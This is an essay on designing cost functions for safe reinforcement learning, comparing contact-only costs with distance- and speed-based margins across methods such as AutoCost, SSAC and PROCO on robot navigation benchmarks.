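### The case for keeping the rule sparse

Defenders of sparse costs can reply that such costs are easier to specify correctly. Anyone can check a rule such as "1 for touching a bomb". A cost that rises as the robot approaches needs a starting distance and a shape, and either of these can be wrong, whether a person writes the cost or a search finds it, as in AutoCost. The sparse rule also leaves the agent freer, because it doesn't penalise harmless manoeuvres such as passing very close to a bomb, without touching it, to reach an apple.

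Low and colleagues provide some support for this view, arguing that hand-shaped costs are often brittle. They give the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A fixed penalty for time spent outside the lane can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can a binary rule against leaving the lane. A sparse cost is easy to get right when the harm is a simple event, such as a collision, but much harder when the harm depends on circumstances.

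The argument about freedom holds for the best policy, but an agent has to find that policy first. If the critic predicts almost no cost until contact, as it did on the highway task, the agent can't reliably tell a safe close pass from an imminent collision. It may keep colliding or avoid the whole area, and in either case it doesn't use the freedom the rule allows.

RCI suggests that designers can keep the sparse rule as the definition of harm, hold the agent to a limit on violations, and train it with a denser signal derived from the rule. With undiscounted costs, this doesn't change which policies are acceptable. But the denser signal still has to come from actual violations. Researchers can run more simulated episodes until there are enough collisions to learn from, whereas a robot learning in the real world would have to cause real collisions.

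## Costs that start at contact and costs that start earlier

Methods such as RCI spread the cost of a violation over the steps that led to it, but a near miss still adds nothing to the episode's total. This is because almost all the rules in the four benchmarks are contact-only costs, which stay at zero until the robot touches an object or crosses a boundary. The exception is the distance cost for gremlins in Safety Gym's code. Newer benchmarks have kept this design. *CRAX* has five types of constraint, covering hazards, speed, height, ground contact and boundaries, and in all five the cost starts only once the robot has broken the rule.

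### The price of a near miss

Suppose a robot has to drive past a round hazard with a radius of 20 cm, starting 1 metre from the hazard's centre and ending 1 metre from it on the opposite side. If cost starts at contact, passing 1 cm from the hazard's edge and passing 30 cm from it both have a cost of zero. The closer path is shorter and leaves more time to earn reward, so it is the better path when judged by reward and cost alone.

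A real robot doesn't follow its planned path exactly, so the calculations for the table include a sideways position error on each pass, assumed to be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The robot is modeled as a point that takes the shortest path for each gap.

| Planned gap | Path length | Chance of entering the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 204.4 cm | 16% |
| 2 cm | 204.9 cm | 2.3% |
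| 3 cm | 205.3 cm | 0.1% |
| 30 cm | 225.6 cm | practically zero |

Widening the gap from 1 cm to 3 cm makes an accident more than 100 times less likely and adds less than 1 cm to the path, or about half a step for a robot that moves 2 cm per step. But if the simulator has no position errors, the agent gains nothing from taking the longer path.

Adding the errors to the simulator helps, because close passes then sometimes incur a cost. But the agent has a reason to widen the gap only until its average cost is within the limit. If it made 100 passes per episode at 1 cm and each accident incurred a cost of 1, its average cost would be 16, which is within a limit of 25.

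In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested how trained agents cope with errors in what they observe. They trained agents on the Run and Circle tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, using PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, then altered each observation by whichever change within a small range would do the most harm. The Car's average cost rose from 0.16 to 184 in Run and from 1.3 to 89 in Circle.

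These figures are a worst case, because ordinary sensor noise would do less damage than errors chosen to cause harm. But they show that a low average cost is a poor measure of how far an agent stays from the boundary. The Car in Run had almost no cost under normal conditions, yet it must have been driving close enough to the speed limit or the track's edge for small errors to push it over.

Liu and colleagues also trained agents while the harmful errors were present. In Run, these agents kept about 90% of the original reward and had almost no cost under the same kinds of attack. In Circle, they kept about 60% of the reward, and their average cost under attack was at most 9. The agents in effect learned to leave a gap, although the cost rule hadn't changed.

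### What the cost critic can anticipate

One argument for contact-only costs is that the agent can still learn to turn away before contact. In Safety Gym, simulated lidar (a set of distance readings) detects a hazard well before the robot reaches it, and the cost critic learns to predict, from these earlier states, the cost of entering it.

The reply is correct, but the critic predicts future cost under the current policy, not closeness to danger. If that policy reliably passes a hazard at 1 cm, the true future cost is zero, and an accurate critic will predict zero.

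During training, the agent explores by varying its actions at random, so some close passes end inside the hazard and the critic learns to predict a cost for them. This gives the agent a reason to leave a gap about as wide as its random swerves. Gronauer reduces the noise during training, which may also shrink the gap. The agent also has less reason to get better at anticipating hazards once its average cost is below the limit.

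MICE, the algorithm of Gao and colleagues, adds an extra cost near unsafe states stored in memory. This cost works like a temporary margin, a band around a hazard in which the agent already incurs a cost. It fades as the critic's estimates improve, so the final policy is subject to the original cost rule.

Gao and colleagues tested whether any extra cost would work by replacing theirs with fixed constants of 3, 5 and 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This makes sense because a constant raises the cost of every state equally, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one path over another. An extra cost has to be higher near the hazard to teach the agent to avoid it.

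### Why a limit of zero isn't enough

Setting the cost limit to zero is the obvious remedy if an agent anticipates only as much as it must to meet the limit, but it did not eliminate cost when He and colleagues tried it with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym. Although both algorithms brought the average cost down to about 0.5 with a limit of 0.5, neither reached zero with a limit of zero, even after training had converged.

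In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) report the same difficulty on a broader benchmark with 72 ready-made test set-ups. They set the target cost to zero for every constrained algorithm, but CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods still struggled to eliminate violations.

*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces an algorithm called SSAC, attributes the remaining violations to the timing of the cost. The cost comes only after a dangerous action, so an agent that never took one would forget the danger, much as agents can when costs are rare. On this view, the agent needs a small rate of violations to remember which actions are dangerous.

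He and colleagues next tried cost limits below zero, which no policy can satisfy. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but its reward dropped sharply because CPO doesn't optimize reward when it can't meet the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's results were about the same as with a limit of zero, probably because a larger λ has little effect where the critic predicts almost no cost.

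They then replaced the cost itself with the three approach costs described earlier, but none of these gave both algorithms zero violations and a good reward.

All three approach costs apply at any distance, so they discourage near misses only crudely. In the graded version, the cost is the distance the robot has moved closer to the hazard. If a robot starts 1 metre from the hazard's edge, passing at 30 cm adds 0.70 to the total and passing at 1 cm adds 0.99, so the dangerous pass adds only about 1.4 times as much. Driving from 3 metres away to 2 metres away adds 1.00, more than either pass, although the robot is never in danger.

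### AutoCost's search for a better cost

After these failures, He and colleagues automated the design. AutoCost keeps the benchmark's cost and adds a learned one:

total cost = benchmark cost + learned cost

A very small neural network computes the learned cost. It takes eight lidar readings of the hazards and has four hidden units, which gives it 41 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary search then looks for good values:

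1. Create 50 networks with random values.
2. For each network, train one agent with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian on the total cost.
3. Rank the networks by the benchmark cost that their two agents end up with, and keep the best five. If more than five reach zero violations, keep the ones with the highest reward.
4. Make 50 new networks by adding noise to the values of the best five or rescaling them, then return to step 2.

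The ranking in step 3 leaves out the learned cost. Otherwise a network could improve its score by simply producing lower numbers.

The search ran on a task in which the Point robot drives to goals among hazards. None of the first 50 networks led to zero violations, but more and more did in later rounds. The whole search took about 54 hours, compared with about 4 hours for an ordinary training run on the same task. From the networks that led to zero violations, He and colleagues picked the one with the highest reward.

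They mapped this network's output around a single hazard and found a band of cost next to it. The search had produced this margin even though its instructions didn't specify one.

The total learned cost never reached the limit of zero, even though the benchmark cost did. One reason is that the network's output passes through a sigmoid, which is always above zero, so every step adds some learned cost. No policy could have met the limit, so training kept pushing the policy to reduce cost.

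The experiment with negative limits helps to show whether the band or the constant pressure removed the violations. Adding a cost of 0.001 to each step of a 1,000-step episode and keeping a limit of zero is the same as leaving the cost alone and setting the limit to −1. Setting the limit to −1 had almost no effect on PPO-Lagrangian, whereas the learned cost took it to zero violations. For that algorithm at least, the violations seem to have stopped because of where the extra cost was added.

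He and colleagues also trained agents on the learned cost alone. These agents had far fewer violations than agents trained on the benchmark cost alone, but still had some. The search had scored the two costs only together, so this isn't a fair test of what a learned cost could do by itself.

### Does the learned cost transfer?

To test whether the learned cost transfers to other tasks, He and colleagues reused the same network on three new tasks for the Point robot, which replaced the hazards with pillars, the goal task with box-pushing, or both. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations on all three with the learned cost and on none without it, though their reward was lower with the learned cost.

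The network also worked for both algorithms with the Car robot. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations. CPO earned no meaningful reward with or without the learned cost, so its failure probably has more to do with difficulty controlling Doggo than with the margin.

The transfer is impressive for a network with 41 parameters, but all the tasks share the same kind of lidar and similar obstacles. He and colleagues acknowledge that the network depends on Safety Gym's features and that other algorithms may need a more conservative cost. The search also trains 100 agents per round, all of which violate the constraint while they learn, so it is practical only in a simulator.

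### How wide should a margin be?

A designer could skip the search and write a margin by hand. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses the simplest form, a cost of 1 whenever the robot is closer to an obstacle than a chosen safe distance. In the example with position errors, a safe distance of 3 cm would cut the risk to 0.1% per pass if the agent kept that distance.

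He and colleagues compared their learned cost with hand-written margins of several sizes. The margin they label "3x" also led to zero violations, under both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but the learned cost earned much more reward. They suggest this is because their search favoured high reward among the networks with zero violations. That is probably right, but the search also gave the learned cost the benefit of hundreds of trials, while the hand-written margin had only a few. Testing more margin widths and shapes would make the comparison fairer to the human designer.

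They also argue that writing a margin by hand is unrealistic because it requires knowing the hazard's size and the robot's distance from it at every step. This objection applies more to a real robot that has only its sensors than to the benchmarks, where the simulator already computes both values to decide whether the robot is inside a hazard.

Wide margins use up space quickly. Eight hazards with a radius of 20 cm cover about 11% of a 3-by-3-metre floor like the one in Goal1. Starting the cost 10 cm outside each hazard would raise this to 25%. At three times the radius, the eight circles would have a combined area equal to the whole floor, although overlaps would leave some space free. An agent with a strict cost limit might then have no free path to its goal, even where a careful robot could pass safely.

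A margin discourages near misses, but it can also make their cost closer to that of a violation. Suppose a 0-or-1 cost starts 10 cm outside a hazard with a radius of 20 cm, and the robot moves 2 cm per step. A straight path that stays 5 cm outside the hazard costs about 17, and a path through its centre costs 30. Without the margin, these paths would cost 0 and 20.

The limit matters as much as the margin's width, because the margin prevents violations only if the limit on entering it is strict. With this margin and a limit of 25, an agent could still drive through the centre of the hazard in five episodes out of six.

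Adding the margin's cost to the original cost, as AutoCost does, keeps the cost higher in the hazard than in the margin around it. In the same example, the near miss would still incur a cost of 17, but the central crossing would incur 50. Researchers can also give the hazard a limit of zero and the margin a separate, looser limit. In either case, they should evaluate the agent on the original cost, as He and colleagues did, because an agent that enters only the margin has harmed nothing.

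### Margins that grow with speed

A fixed margin treats a robot creeping towards a hazard and one racing towards it the same way, although the fast one needs more room to stop. SSAC deals with this by using a safety index, which rises both as the robot gets closer and as it approaches faster:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k ḋ

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, and ḋ is the rate at which d changes, which is negative when the robot is approaching. The designer chooses σ, n and k. An index above zero means danger.

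With n = 1, d_min = 0.2, σ = 0.05 and k = 0.5 (invented values), the index reaches zero at a distance of 0.25 metres plus half the approach speed. A robot approaching at 0.1 metres per second has to react at 0.30 metres, and one approaching at 1 metre per second at 0.75 metres. A robot moving away at 0.5 metres per second can be right beside the obstacle without breaking the rule.

SSAC requires each step to leave the index below zero or reduce it by at least a set amount η, rather than limiting the sum of the index over an episode. One network learns to predict how each action will change the index one step ahead, and another sets a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state.

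With a contact-only cost, the critic needs examples of violations to learn which actions are dangerous. The index changes whenever the robot moves closer to or further from an obstacle, so the critic can also learn this from safe steps, even after the agent has stopped violating the constraint.

The paper tested SSAC with the Point robot in four Safety Gym set-ups, which had hazards or pillars of different sizes. Over five random seeds, the trained SSAC policies had zero violations, which the standard algorithms did not achieve. SSAC did have some violations early in training. It also earned less reward than some of the other algorithms, partly because their agents took shortcuts through the hazards.

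A second test used a simulated car turning left across traffic. The researchers added random errors to the car's observations, including errors with a standard deviation of up to 20 cm in the positions of other vehicles. The index varied more, but the policy still satisfied the constraint in the reported cases. Errors like these make a 1 cm gap unsafe, and the result suggests that a margin based on distance and speed can compensate for much of them. The few remaining collisions happened when other vehicles drove into the car, sometimes after it had stopped.

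Approach speed also matters when the hazard moves. Zhao and colleagues include "ghosts", which have the same cost rule as hazards but move slowly towards the robot. Agents trained on reward alone had much higher costs with ghosts than with hazards, whichever robot they controlled. A gap that is adequate for a fixed hazard may close with a ghost even if the robot stays still. The index rises as soon as the distance starts to shrink.

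Someone still has to choose σ, n and k, and a poor choice can leave the agent in states where no action satisfies the rule. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) instead learns where the cost should start. It estimates how badly a car could violate the constraint even with the best possible control, allowing for disturbances. The cost is zero wherever the car can still stay safe, then rises gradually to 1 as the situation worsens.

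In principle, it is most sensible for a cost to start when a collision becomes unavoidable, because the cost then applies before contact but not to harmless close passes. The difficulty is in estimating when a collision has become unavoidable. If the estimate is too optimistic, the cost starts too late for the car to respond.

### Checking what the policy would do

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism of indicator costs. The agent learns from a collision that an action was bad in one state, but not that the same action would be bad in nearby states. It has to collide many more times to learn this.

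Their alternative starts from simple rules, which they call properties. One is "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward", and two others cover turning left and right. Training then includes three extra steps:

1. Check whether the robot's current state falls under any of the rules.
2. If so, pick other states at random to which the same rule applies, such as states with an obstacle just ahead and the goal in some other direction.
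3. Feed these states to the policy, and count how often it would choose the forbidden action. The share becomes a penalty on the reward.

If the policy would drive forward in 30 of 100 such states, the penalty is 0.3. The robot can learn from these potential collisions without visiting any of the 100 states. With 100 samples, the estimate took about 0.05 seconds, compared with more than two and a half minutes for exact verification, and differed from the exact result by about 0.7% on average.

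"Close" in these rules means within 5% of the normalised distance reading, which Marchesini and colleagues measured as the minimum the robot needs to turn away at full speed. The rules therefore include a margin, but they don't penalise the robot just for being inside it. A robot can drive alongside a wall without penalty if its policy wouldn't turn into the wall, whereas a penalty based on distance alone would discourage such close passes.

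The agents learned to steer a small wheeled robot to goals and were then tested in a larger arena with new obstacles that the robot could pass through. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The violation score is the percentage of choices that were unsafe.

| Training method | Goals reached | Cost | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring safety | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| PPO with a penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
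| PPO with the rule-based penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

Agents trained with the rule-based penalty reached 20% more goals than those trained with the collision penalty, at 30% lower cost. They also reached three times as many goals as PPO-Lagrangian at the same cost. However, PPO-Lagrangian's cost limit came from the cost achieved with the collision penalty, so its training gave no incentive to lower cost further.

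In an exact check of the policies trained with fixed obstacles, the one with the rule-based penalty would still drive forward in 23% of the states with an obstacle close ahead, compared with 25% for PPO without any penalty. The robot may never reach some of these states in practice, but the lower collision count doesn't mean that the policy had learned the rule.

The method also worked on Bullet-Safety-Gym's Run task with the Drone, where safety rules are harder to write by hand. Marchesini and colleagues used only program-generated rules there. After each unsafe step, the program defined a small region around the state and discouraged similar actions within it. This gave the best balance of reward and cost, while PPO-Lagrangian had difficulty keeping the cost within a limit of 20. The designer chooses only the size of the region, but the agent has to break the constraint at least once before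 any region exists.

### Learning a margin from safe data

If a person stops a robot whenever it is about to crash, its recordings contain no violations to learn from. In the last recorded steps, the robot may already have been moving too fast to stop in time by itself, but an agent trained on these recordings would treat those states as safe.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PROCO. A large language model reads a description of the task and its safety rule, then writes a cost function that deliberately marks states near the unsafe ones as well. To pass the researchers' check, the function must flag all of up to 100 unsafe examples and only a limited share of the safe recordings. If it fails, the language model tries again with feedback.

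PROCO also learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate what could happen after each recorded state. The margin helps because prediction errors build up with every simulated step. If the cost starts earlier, the method can detect that a violation is unavoidable after fewer steps, while its predictions are still fairly accurate.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and counted an agent as safe if its average episode cost was at most 10. They added PROCO to three existing algorithms. One of these, FISOR, was safe on none of the tasks without PROCO and on 15 with it, and its average cost fell from 107 to 6. Safety was poor when they no longer asked the language model for a cost stricter than the rule, so this added strictness was an important part of the method.

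The improvement came with a large drop in reward. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the recordings, FISOR's average fell from 0.50 to 0.14. It fell from 0.73 to 0.35 on PointGoal1 and from 0.59 to 0.08 on the more crowded PointGoal2, so the agent there had become safe largely by giving up the task.
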